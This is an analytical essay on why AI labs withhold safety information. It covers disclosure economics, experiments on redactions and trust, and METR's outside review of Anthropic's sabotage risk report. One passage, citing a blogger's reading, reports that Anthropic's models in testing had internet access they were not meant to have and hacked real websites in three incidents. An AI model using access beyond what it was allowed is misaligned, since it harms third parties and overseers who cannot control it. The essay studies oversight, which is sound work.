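In its GPT-4 notice, OpenAI cited competition and safety together for a list of items, so readers could not tell which reason applied to which item. In March 2023, the day after the launch, The Verge published James Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist at the time. Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became powerful enough to do a great deal of harm.

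By this account, competition alone would probably have been enough reason to withhold the information in 2023, and safety alone might not have been. Sutskever did not go through the list item by item, but he said OpenAI withheld the training data for "pretty much the same reason" as the number of parameters.

Critics concentrated on the training data, which they thought OpenAI should disclose for safety reasons. Ben Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, argued that people need to know what a model learned from to judge its biases and decide where not to use it. Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote a 2018 proposal for documenting datasets, accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies", according to Vice's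 *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*.

Sutskever saw merit in the idea that having more people study models would help develop safeguards, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access to its systems. But using a model does not reveal what is in its training data, so this access only partly answers Schmidt. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't be the ones to decide.

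Schmidt also doubted that OpenAI had given all its reasons. He pointed out that hiding the training data makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work, as artists were then suing the makers of image generators. When The Verge asked Sutskever about this, he replied that training data "is technology". He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence doesn't show that the data contained any, but the legal risk was real for the industry. Anthropic later settled a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Fear of such a case could lead a company to withhold its data even if it had no rivals and no malicious readers. OpenAI's notice does not mention legal risk.

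When a lab gives more than one reason for withholding information, an outside reviewer can sometimes help show which mattered most. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and agreed that the redactions fell under the company's two grounds, misuse and commercial sensitivity. The redacted details covered how Anthropic filtered its data and trained its models, how the models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR wrote that these details would plausibly benefit competitors but gave no example of how they might help someone misuse a model, so commercial secrecy seems to have been the main reason.

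### Four items under the test

| Item | Reason that could be enough alone | What the lab could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Commercial secrecy, if rivals cannot already estimate it | A rounded figure, or the exact one once it is out of date |
| Training compute | Commercial secrecy; helping others move faster, if the figure reveals an unexpectedly cheap method | A rounded figure |
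| Biological test protocol | Misuse; for the questions, also keeping them out of training data | The number of questions, the scoring method and usually the result |
| Failed safety test | Misuse or security, while others could exploit the weakness | That the model failed, and how serious the failure was |

Information can be important even when there is a good reason to withhold it. METR thought Anthropic was right to redact estimates of how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown between models. But METR also judged that the only redactions material to its assessment were these estimates and some details of how two models differed.

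Withholding a failed safety test is the hardest choice to justify with the reasons labs give. A lab may have to hide the prompt that made the model misbehave, but it seldom has to hide the failure. Yet companies publish less about risks than about abilities. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, while only 4 tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Fear of helping rivals would not explain this difference, since ability scores reveal more about a lab's lead than risk results do. Wan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that good scores help to sell a model, while reports of risk can invite lawsuits. A lab worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep a failed test even from reviewers bound to secrecy, because their questions could create a record for a court to demand.

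## What should a reader infer from a stated omission?

Economists have studied a version of this question since around 1980. In it, a seller knows how good a product is, and a buyer who doesn't know must decide what to infer from what the seller leaves out. A lab with an unpublished safety test is in much the same position as the seller, and a reader of its report is in the buyer's.

### Why a seller would tell everything

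Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the merchant knows the exact number. The merchant may label a box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the merchant promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. A merchant who expects buyers to think this way does best to write the true number on the box.

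Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result in the same year. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", since the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. A salesman can always disclose everything, so no salesman will accept a lower estimate of his product than full disclosure would give him. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they underrate no product, they can't overrate any either. Every salesman therefore ends up with the same estimate as if he had disclosed everything.

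For this to work, disclosure must cost nothing, buyers must be able to check what the seller tells them, and they must notice when the seller holds something back. Milgrom grants that the last condition is extreme. In effect, his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a risk report can't verify that, and they can't rerun a lab's tests on a model the lab hasn't released.

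Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many data points. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, if a lab ran 50 tests and reported ten in its system card without explaining how it chose them, a reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer would assume that the other 40 came out no better than the worst of the ten. When Anthropic called the failures in its August report a "representative sample", it was assuring readers that it had not picked the most favourable ones.

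### Why sellers keep quiet anyway

In practice, companies withhold a great deal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers might withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price but not change its future earnings. They seem to have no business reason to keep quiet, but investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast at all. A manager with a bad forecast can therefore say nothing and look like a manager with none. Investors value a silent company somewhat lower because some silent managers are hiding bad news, but they can't assume the worst because others have no forecast to disclose.

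Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, gave a different explanation in 1983. Disclosure can cost a company money, for instance because rivals read it too. A manager with middling news may therefore stay silent because publishing it would raise investors' valuation of the company by less than the disclosure would cost. Investors who understand this don't assume that silence means the worst possible news, even if they are certain that the manager knows something.

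Both explanations apply to AI labs. Outsiders often don't know whether a lab has run a particular test, and publishing a test result can help competitors or attackers.

### A worked example

Let x stand for how reassuring a lab's evidence about a model is, from 0 (alarming) to 1 (entirely reassuring), with every value in between equally likely. The lab wants readers to estimate x as highly as possible. If it publishes the evidence, readers learn x, but publishing also does the lab some harm, c, measured on the same scale, so its net benefit is x − c. If it withholds the evidence, its net benefit is whatever readers guess x to be.

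Suppose publishing is free and everyone knows the lab has evidence. If labs always withheld it, readers would guess 0.5, the average, so a lab with evidence better than 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once such labs publish, the hidden evidence lies between 0 and 0.5, so readers lower their guess to 0.25, and labs above 0.25 start to publish too. This continues until the guess reaches 0 and labs gain nothing by hiding evidence. Economists call this unravelling.

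A cost stops the unravelling partway. Let t be the value of x at which a lab does equally well by publishing or withholding. Labs below t withhold, so readers put withheld evidence at t/2, the average of that range. At the threshold the two choices are equal:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

Readers therefore estimate withheld evidence at t/2 = c. If the cost is 0.1, labs publish only evidence above 0.2, and readers estimate withheld evidence at 0.1. If the cost is 0.3, labs publish only evidence above 0.6, and the estimate rises to 0.3. The estimate rises because a higher cost gives labs with fairly good evidence a reason to withhold it too. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no lab publishes and readers' estimate stays at the average.

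Now suppose that a lab has no evidence with probability 0.25 and cannot prove that it has none. Readers who hear nothing could be dealing with either of two kinds of lab. A lab without evidence has a model of average safety as far as anyone knows, so readers put it at 0.5. A lab that is hiding evidence below t averages t/2, and the chance of meeting one is 0.75t. The readers' estimate, s, is the weighted average:

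s = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t)

With a cost of 0.1, the lab at the threshold gets t − 0.1 by publishing and s by keeping quiet. Setting these equal and multiplying out gives

15t² + 7t − 6 = 0

The positive solution is t ≈ 0.44, so s ≈ 0.34. Readers know that about 57% of the silent labs are hiding something, but they can't tell which ones.

| Cost of publishing | Readers' estimate if they know the lab has evidence | Readers' estimate if the lab has none with probability 0.25 |
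|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### What a lab gives up by announcing

A lab that announces an omission moves from the right-hand column to the middle one. It has told readers that the evidence exists, so it can no longer pass for a lab that has none. If the cost of publishing is 0.1, the announcement lowers readers' estimate from 0.34 to 0.10. At a cost of 0.3 the estimate falls much less, and at 0.5 it doesn't fall.

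Announcing an omission can even help a lab if it persuades readers that the cost of publishing is higher than they had assumed. Readers who assume a cost of 0.1 put a silent lab at 0.34. If the lab announces the omission and convinces them that the cost is 0.4, they put the lab at 0.40. But every lab that withholds evidence would like readers to believe the cost is high, so readers should not give much weight to the assertion alone. They need independent grounds to believe it, such as a reason that makes sense for the particular item.

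Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports the general pattern. In its model, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be before the firm withholds it. In the worked example, the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.20 when readers become certain that the lab has evidence.

A lab can pass off silence as having nothing to disclose only when outsiders don't know whether it has the information. Nobody doubted that OpenAI knew the size of GPT-4, so the company gave up nothing by admitting that it was withholding the number. A lab that admits to withholding an alarming result from an unusual test gives up a great deal, because outsiders may have no idea that the test took place. Labs therefore have good reason to admit withholding facts they obviously know and to stay silent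 about tests nobody has heard of, so a lab's openness about withholding model size is poor evidence that it would be as open about test results.

This gives some support to making notices compulsory. If publishing lowers a lab's payoff by 0.1 and a law forces labs to admit when they are withholding evidence, labs whose evidence puts them between 0.20 and 0.44 will publish it instead of hiding it. Readers will no longer suspect that labs without evidence are hiding something, and will raise their estimate of those labs from 0.34 to 0.50.

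But the same law could discourage testing, because a lab must decide whether to test before it knows the result. Under compulsory notices, a lab that tests averages 0.42 after subtracting any loss from publishing, while a lab that never tests gets 0.50. Without the law, testing is the better choice, at about 0.50 against 0.34. A compulsory notice would work better if readers or regulators also judged a lab less favorably for not testing.

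### How well the assumptions fit

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of disclosure research, reports that the field has no unifying theory and describes the individual models as "highly idiosyncratic (and highly stylized)". The numbers in the example show which way readers' estimates should move, but they are not measurements of any lab.

The example assumes that every reader is sceptical, but experiments suggest that many people are less so. Suppose half of a lab's readers ignore an announced omission and keep assuming 0.5, while the other half reason correctly. With a cost of 0.1, a lab known to have evidence would then publish it only above about 0.47, compared with 0.2 when everyone is sceptical, and readers' estimates of its withheld evidence would average 0.37. Credulous readers therefore misjudge the lab and also give it a reason to publish less, which leaves sceptical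 readers with less information.

The example also treats the cost as the same whatever the evidence shows, but for safety tests the cost often depends on the results. Larch, the hypothetical lab whose model broke into seven of ten practice networks, withheld the results because the details could help attackers. If the model had failed on every network, few details could have helped them. A reader can therefore infer from Larch's reason that the model probably succeeded at something.

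Readers can often infer less about safety from an omission made for commercial reasons. For example, a lab would want to hide how it filters training data whether its model turned out safe or dangerous. Readers can ask whether a lab with good news would have withheld the same information. If so, their best guess about the model's safety should be close to the average for labs, but it should be much lower if only a lab with bad news would have a reason to withhold it.

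Grossman assumes that the seller and buyer will never deal with each other again, to give the seller the strongest possible motive to hide things. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes risk reports regularly. A lab that reports regularly can adopt a fixed rule, such as never publishing its scores on tests about biological weapons, whether they are good or bad. If readers trust the lab to follow the rule, they learn nothing from the missing score and should stay at 0.5.

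Such a rule is hard to keep, though, because a lab with evidence at 0.9 would get 0.8 by publishing but only 0.5 by following the rule. If it makes even one exception for good news, readers have reason to treat the next omission as bad news.

Readers of AI reports can also try a released model themselves and read other researchers' tests of it. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, model a manager facing investors who have private information, and find that public information can lead the manager to disclose more rather than less. They also find that the share price depends on why managers withhold. If investors know that the manager is informed and disclosure is costly, the company's shares trade below the value of its expected cash flows, but if investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, the shares can trade above it. The two columns of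 estimates in the example differ in the same way.

Finally, a reader who wants to assume the worst about a missing capability score must first decide whether a high score or a low one would be worse. A lab's audiences may not agree on this. News that a model is far stronger than its rivals could please investors and alarm a regulator.

### Openly opting out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave a different account of how people interpret omissions. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in a conversation normally assume that the others are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. If a lab lists its safety tests and mentions no failures, a reader who assumes cooperation will conclude that there were none worth mentioning. Grice used the term "implicature" for a message that a speaker conveys in this way without stating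 it.

When information is left out, Grice's listener infers that nothing important is missing, while Milgrom's buyer infers that whatever is missing must be bad. The listener's inference is usually reasonable when a friend is giving directions, and the buyer's is more reasonable when a salesman is describing a product. Both apply to some extent to a safety report, because a lab writes it to inform the public but also has an interest in what the public concludes.

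Grice noted that a speaker can openly opt out of cooperating, for example by saying "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." A listener who hears this can no longer assume that the speaker has mentioned everything important. An announced omission likewise keeps a trusting reader from taking the lab's silence to mean that there was nothing to report. This is the main benefit of a notice for readers, and in the economists' models it is also why a notice hurts the lab.

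Another of Grice's examples shows how a speaker can give too little information without opting out. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The asker naturally concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town, since a more exact answer would have been a guess. People infer ignorance from a vague answer but knowledge from an open refusal. A lab therefore gives up the cover that Dye described if it writes "We are withholding our evidence on this risk," but keeps it if it writes "We have limited evidence on this risk," even when that evidence is a single alarming test.

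A reader can infer from an honest opt-out that the lab has relevant information and thinks some other consideration outweighs the reader's interest in it. The reader can also learn roughly what the information concerns. The refusal alone doesn't show that the information is bad, because someone who has promised to keep a secret will refuse to discuss it even if it is dull.

Opting out also applies only to the subject the speaker names, and the listener still assumes cooperation on every other subject. Readers of OpenAI's o1 announcement could therefore take its openness about the hidden chain of thought as a sign that nothing else was missing.

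### When readers guess the missing number

Readers who know that a number exists often try to estimate it, and they can get it wrong even if nobody has tried to mislead them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported.

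Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, was among those whose estimates now looked too high. He explained his mistake in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of Kaplan's figures. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. The guess had to fit the profit margins he thought Anthropic earned when customers used the models, and those margins depend on a model's size and how efficiently the chips run it.

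Nesov had assumed that the chips achieved 60% to 70% of their theoretical performance, but he lowered this to about 40% after reading Kaplan's figures. He also cut his estimates of the parameters the model uses for each token, from 650 billion to 450 billion, and of the computing power used to train it, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. He changed his assumptions about the number format used in training and the amount of data per parameter too. His earlier estimate had been consistent with the margins, but so was a much smaller one. A reader can check such a guess against all public information and still be wrong by a factor of three or more.

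Errors like this matter because people use the estimates in arguments about policy. backslashN, the user who started the discussion, thought the news was very bad for proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a leading model needs less compute than people believed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

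Extreme scepticism would not have protected readers from this error, because it is unclear what the worst case is. A high figure is bad news to someone who doubts Anthropic's technical skill, since it suggests that the company needs a lot of compute to get its results, but someone who hopes to control AI by monitoring compute would fear a low figure. If that second reader had assumed the worst, as Milgrom's buyer does, they would have come closer to the truth than the public estimates did, but only because they happened to fear a low figure.

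Kaplan's statement also covered only "most" of the models released that year. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Grossman's apple buyer would similarly ask why the label did not promise "all". A reader can infer that there are probably exceptions, but still has to guess which models they are and how much compute they used.

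The month before Kaplan's article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a chart of how the loss of the company's models had fallen over time. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own curve. Pachocki's decision may have made publishing easier for Anthropic, which no longer had to be the first to reveal its progress. Now that two leading labs have published their curves, another lab that withholds its own will find it harder to convince readers that publishing would hurt it too much, and they will have more reason to suspect that it doesn't like what the curve shows.

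## Does announcing an omission preserve trust?

### Trust and trustworthiness

Announcing an omission can change both how much readers trust a lab and how much they should. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude readers hold towards a lab, whereas trustworthiness depends on the lab's honesty, competence and reliability. In *What makes a Good Auditor*, O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost the money, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, O'Neill says the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

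A notice that information is being withheld can raise trust in a lab without making the lab more trustworthy. This happens when readers take openness about withholding a model's size as a sign that the lab would be as open about a failed test. Conversely, a lab that starts marking redactions it used to make silently has become more honest, but readers who see the marks for the first time may trust it less. A finding that notices lower trust therefore does not necessarily count against using them.

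O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, says that deception, not secrecy, is "the real enemy of trust". People trust doctors and relatives who keep a great deal to themselves. She warns that openness can make people less honest, because someone who knows a document will become public may fill it with bland or evasive statements. In her view, people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. On this account, an honest notice of an omission doesn't damage trust, but it gives readers little reason to trust the lab unless they can check something in it.

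She is also wary of surveys, because people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep relying on it. The experiments below mostly record questionnaire answers.

### Black boxes over blank space

The closest experiment to a redacted risk report is in *Classified or Coverup* (2016), where Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues studied how redactions in government documents affect belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800. The plane exploded soon after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. The conspiracy theory was that the US Navy hit the plane with a missile by accident and the government covered it up. The researchers wanted a theory that was widely known but not so famous that people had fixed opinions about it.

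In 2014 they recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a balanced paragraph about the two explanations and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups. Two groups read three government documents that supported the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of radar evidence and the conclusions of the accident report. Both groups saw the same words, but one group's copies also had black boxes over blank space, so that officials seemed to have removed something. The third group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook. Afterwards everyone judged how likely five statements were, for example that a US missile had shot down the plane. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 6, with higher scores for greater belief in the conspiracy.

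The participants had no explanation for the boxes, which might have made them more suspicious. The researchers therefore repeated the study in 2015 with 2,515 new participants. This time they told the group with the boxes that the government had removed details of airline procedures and military operations to protect aviation safety and national security.

| What participants read | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
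|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

"Believers" are people whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. In 2014 the boxes raised average belief by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that still cancelled most of the documents' benefit. Compared with the recipes, the documents lowered belief by 0.27 points without boxes but only 0.08 points with them, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants spent almost the same time on both versions (285 and 287 seconds), so they had not skipped the redacted one.

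In 2015 the documents with boxes kept about half of their effect, but the explanation may not be the reason. Everyone who saw boxes that year also saw an explanation, so comparing boxes with and without one means comparing two different samples a year apart. The boxes raised belief by 0.19 points in the earlier study and 0.14 in the later one, and the margin of error on each figure is larger than the difference between them. The appendix by Nyhan and colleagues therefore supports only the conclusion that a plausible explanation did not remove the suspicion. It is still unknown whether the explanation reduced it.

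The researchers had expected the boxes to matter most to people already inclined towards conspiracy theories, such as those who agreed that a small, secretive group decides much of what happens in the world. They found no such difference in either study. A lab therefore can't assume that only people prone to conspiracy theories will mind its redactions.

The participants were not representative of the American public, and nearly half were under 30. The studies also measured belief in a conspiracy theory rather than trust in the publisher. In both years, the boxes had their largest effect on the statement most closely related to trust, that the government was covering up the true cause of the crash. The boxes hid no information, and Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a stronger effect, but they did not test this.

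*New Monkey Cage*, a post by Nyhan and two former students, discusses a real case in which the US government kept 28 pages out of a 2002 congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, allegedly to protect its relationship with Saudi Arabia. The public knew that the pages existed and how many there were, but claims of a cover-up grew until a congressional committee released them in 2016.

### The price of marking a gap

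Nyhan and colleagues concluded that governments should be more transparent when they publish documents to dispel a conspiracy theory. A lab with a good reason to withhold something can't fully follow that advice. It must either mark the omission or hide it, and only a comparison of these two options can show whether announcing an omission preserves trust.

The Flight 800 studies can be read as a comparison of marked and silent omissions, although the researchers did not present them that way. Both groups saw the same words, so the version without redaction boxes looks like a document from which officials had silently cut text. Readers found that version more reassuring. If nobody ever discovers a silent omission, a lab that marks its redactions attracts slightly more suspicion than a less honest lab that doesn't.

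The studies leave out discovery. Let *a* be the trust a lab loses by announcing an omission, *d* the trust it loses if readers find out about a silent one, and *p* the chance that they do. A lab that cares only about its reputation does better to announce when

p × d > a, or p > a/d

If being found out would lose the lab five times as much trust as announcing the omission, the lab should announce whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. The Flight 800 results give a rough idea of *a*, at least for one kind of document, but no information about *d*. The chance of discovery also varies from item to item. A former employee or a later report may be more likely to reveal an embarrassing incident that many people worked on than a test that three people ran.

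The recipe group also allows a comparison between publishing a redacted document and publishing none. The redacted documents did no worse than the recipes in 2014 and somewhat better in 2015. These studies don't support a lab's fear that a redacted report would be worse than no report.

### Too kind to the facts, too hard on the person

Disclosure theory predicts that people will assume the worst about whatever a well-informed seller withholds. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, using a game in which a sender could share private information with a receiver or withhold it. Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They would have gained nothing by withholding it if receivers had been fully sceptical, but many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on how accurate their guesses were.

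Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Senders evidently knew they could withhold information without being penalized, so they were not just being cautious. In this situation, credulous readers give a lab a reason to publish less.

Experiments on personal secrets seem to suggest the opposite. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge someone who declines to answer a question. In one design, participants chose between two possible dates. The "revealer" admitted to very unattractive behaviour, such as frequently failing to tell partners about a sexually transmitted disease. The "hider" gave equally bad answers to some questions and declined to answer others. Participants repeatedly preferred the revealer, even though the hider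 was at worst as bad and quite possibly better, as Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette (2016). According to Discover, participants playing an employer also preferred a job applicant who admitted to using drugs over one who left the question blank.

Participants disliked the refusal to answer because it made the person seem less trustworthy. John had first supposed that they were assuming the worst about the missing answers, but she told the Harvard Gazette that the experiments repeatedly failed to support this. Participants judged people harshly when those people had chosen to withhold information, which suggests that a lab might lose less trust over an omission that someone else imposed on it. People also failed to foresee this reaction, and often withheld unflattering information about themselves when revealing it would have served them better.

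These results are compatible because Jin and colleagues measured what participants believed about the missing information, while John and colleagues measured what participants thought of the person who withheld it. Larch's model, for instance, broke into seven of ten practice networks. A reader who learns only that Larch is withholding the results might trust the company less for refusing and still underestimate the danger, guessing that the model broke into two or three. If Larch adds that the results crossed its threshold for alarm, it corrects that guess, whether or not the reader thinks better of the company.

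Both sets of experiments compare a visible refusal with an answer. The receivers in the game knew that the senders had something to share, and anyone looking at a hider's profile could see which questions were blank. No participant had to judge someone who had removed the question without saying so. It is also unclear how well results about dating apply to companies. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) discussed this research alongside another study from the same school and reported that sharing information could benefit individuals but hurt businesses.

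### Unwelcome facts about vaccines

A lab that admits to a bad result may care both whether people trust it and whether they keep using its models. Research on COVID-19 vaccines shows that these can move in opposite directions. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read a message that was open about a vaccine's drawbacks, and others read a vague one. The open message made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities.

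Petersen argues that the trust is worth more in the long run, because authorities will need it for the next dose or the next crisis. A lab might weigh this differently, because it loses customers now, while much of the benefit of a trusting public may come later or go to the industry as a whole.

Openness does not always reduce trust. In a British trial described by The Communication Initiative, researchers gave 2,928 adults either a persuasive message about a vaccine, adapted from the National Health Service's website, or a balanced version that set out benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the balanced version did not seem less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more than the persuasive one.

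Stedtnitz and colleagues studied what happens when bad news arrives later, which the other experiments leave out. In December 2020 they told 2,165 people about a hypothetical vaccine and gave only some of them an uncertainty range around the figures for its safety and effectiveness. Stating the range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants later learned that the vaccine had done worse than expected, though still within the range, and those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who had not. A notice that results are being withheld might protect a lab in a similar way if those results later leaked. By the same logic, it would offer little protection if the leaked results were worse than the notice had led readers to expect.

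Some evidence suggests that unannounced omissions are not always as hard to notice as they were in the Flight 800 documents. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccines. Of these, 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of the 265 felt that key information had been missing. The survey had no comparison group, though, and people who already distrust a message may be quick to find something missing from it.

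Participants in the vaccine experiments saw either the unwelcome facts or a message that left them out without saying so. Petersen's results therefore support full disclosure over vagueness. Applying them to an announced omission requires a further assumption, because the announcement reveals that a fact exists but not what it is. Of all these experiments, only those on Flight 800 compared a marked omission with something like a silent one, which nobody discovered.

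### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments involved an AI company, and three differences make it risky to apply their numbers to one.

Nyhan and colleagues could treat extra suspicion as a mistake because the government's account of Flight 800 was well supported and the redaction boxes hid nothing. When a lab redacts a result that would alarm its readers, suspicion is warranted. If Larch's notice makes people trust Larch less, their trust has become more accurate. To measure whether notices have this effect, an experiment would have to vary both what the boxes hid and whether readers saw them, then check whether readers trusted labs with good results more than labs with bad ones.

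Risk reports also have a different audience from the Flight 800 studies, whose participants spent under five minutes on the documents and had no stake in the answer. Many readers of a risk report are journalists, researchers or officials who will read the next one too. This experience might make them better at interpreting omissions, since the receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's game needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough. But labs seldom publish redacted passages later, so even regular readers rarely find out whether they guessed right.

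The proportion of redacted text also differs. A reader who finds five redactions in a long report full of unflattering detail may not react like someone looking at three short documents covered in black boxes. Nyhan and colleagues list the number and position of redactions among the things that others should test.

### How one expert reader responded

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had been sceptical of Anthropic's plan to publish regular risk reports. After reading the August 2026 edition, he wrote that he had been wrong, and that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones the company described, but he would not have expected it to tell the public about all of them. Like the participants in Petersen's experiments, he thought better of the source for admitting unwelcome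 facts.

His approval depended on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, and he did not trust everything in the report. He agreed that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, though he doubted the value of some of the evidence. He rejected the claim that the company had considered enough kinds of threat, and found several other claims hard for an outsider to evaluate. He also pointed out that during tests Anthropic's models had internet access they were not supposed to have, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records. This raises a doubt about the company's competence that candour can't settle, because a lab can't disclose a failure it has missed.

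thezvi judged particular claims on the evidence for them instead of adopting one attitude to the whole company, which is close to what O'Neill recommends. Few members of the public will read a whole risk report that closely.

Ben Schmidt responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-4 notice, which he took as proof that the company had closed itself off. Both companies announced their omissions, but Anthropic also gave a long account of its own failures, while OpenAI gave its notice in place of the information Schmidt most wanted. Two reactions can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that expert readers judge a notice largely by how much else the lab discloses with it.

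## Can outside reviewers vouch for what the public cannot read?

Even an expert has to guess what a lab removed from its public risk report. An outside reviewer with the full version can check, and can tell the public something about the missing text without repeating it. Anthropic increasingly relies on such reviewers. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks.

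### How a review works

The reviewer compares the full text with the version the lab plans to publish to see what the lab has taken out. If the full version leaves a question open, the reviewer asks the lab for more evidence. The reviewer then judges whether the redactions are justified, whether they affect anything important, and whether the lab's conclusions are right. Before publication, the lab usually checks the review for confidential information. Depending on the agreement, it may be able to remove passages or block the review, so METR attaches a redaction summary.

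METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this way. Besides the two versions of the report, METR received a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which it expected to base its judgment, and followed up in writing and in interviews. For instance, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. METR printed the checklist in its review and disclosed that it could not publish Anthropic's responses.

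Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions by four criteria.

| Criterion | What METR had to judge | METR's verdict on the pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much | Relatively small redactions of technical detail, all marked where they occur |
| Justification | Whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public | The redacted information fits the stated reasons |
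| Balance | Whether the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency | Reasonable, because disclosure would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction is material to METR's disagreements with the report | Only the estimates of growth in effective compute and some details of how models differed are material to METR's assessment |

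Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the lab marked all its redactions or only some. METR had both the redacted and full versions and could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction, which METR said gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was unaffected. However, comparing the two versions would not have revealed a finding that Anthropic had never written into the report.

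METR went further on materiality than Anthropic had asked. The materiality criterion covers only redactions that bear on the reviewer's disagreements, and Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses a similar test. But hidden evidence can also be the reason a reviewer agrees. METR said it relied on redacted information when it accepted that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1, which it would not have had to disclose under a strict reading of the criterion.

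### A summary in place of a number

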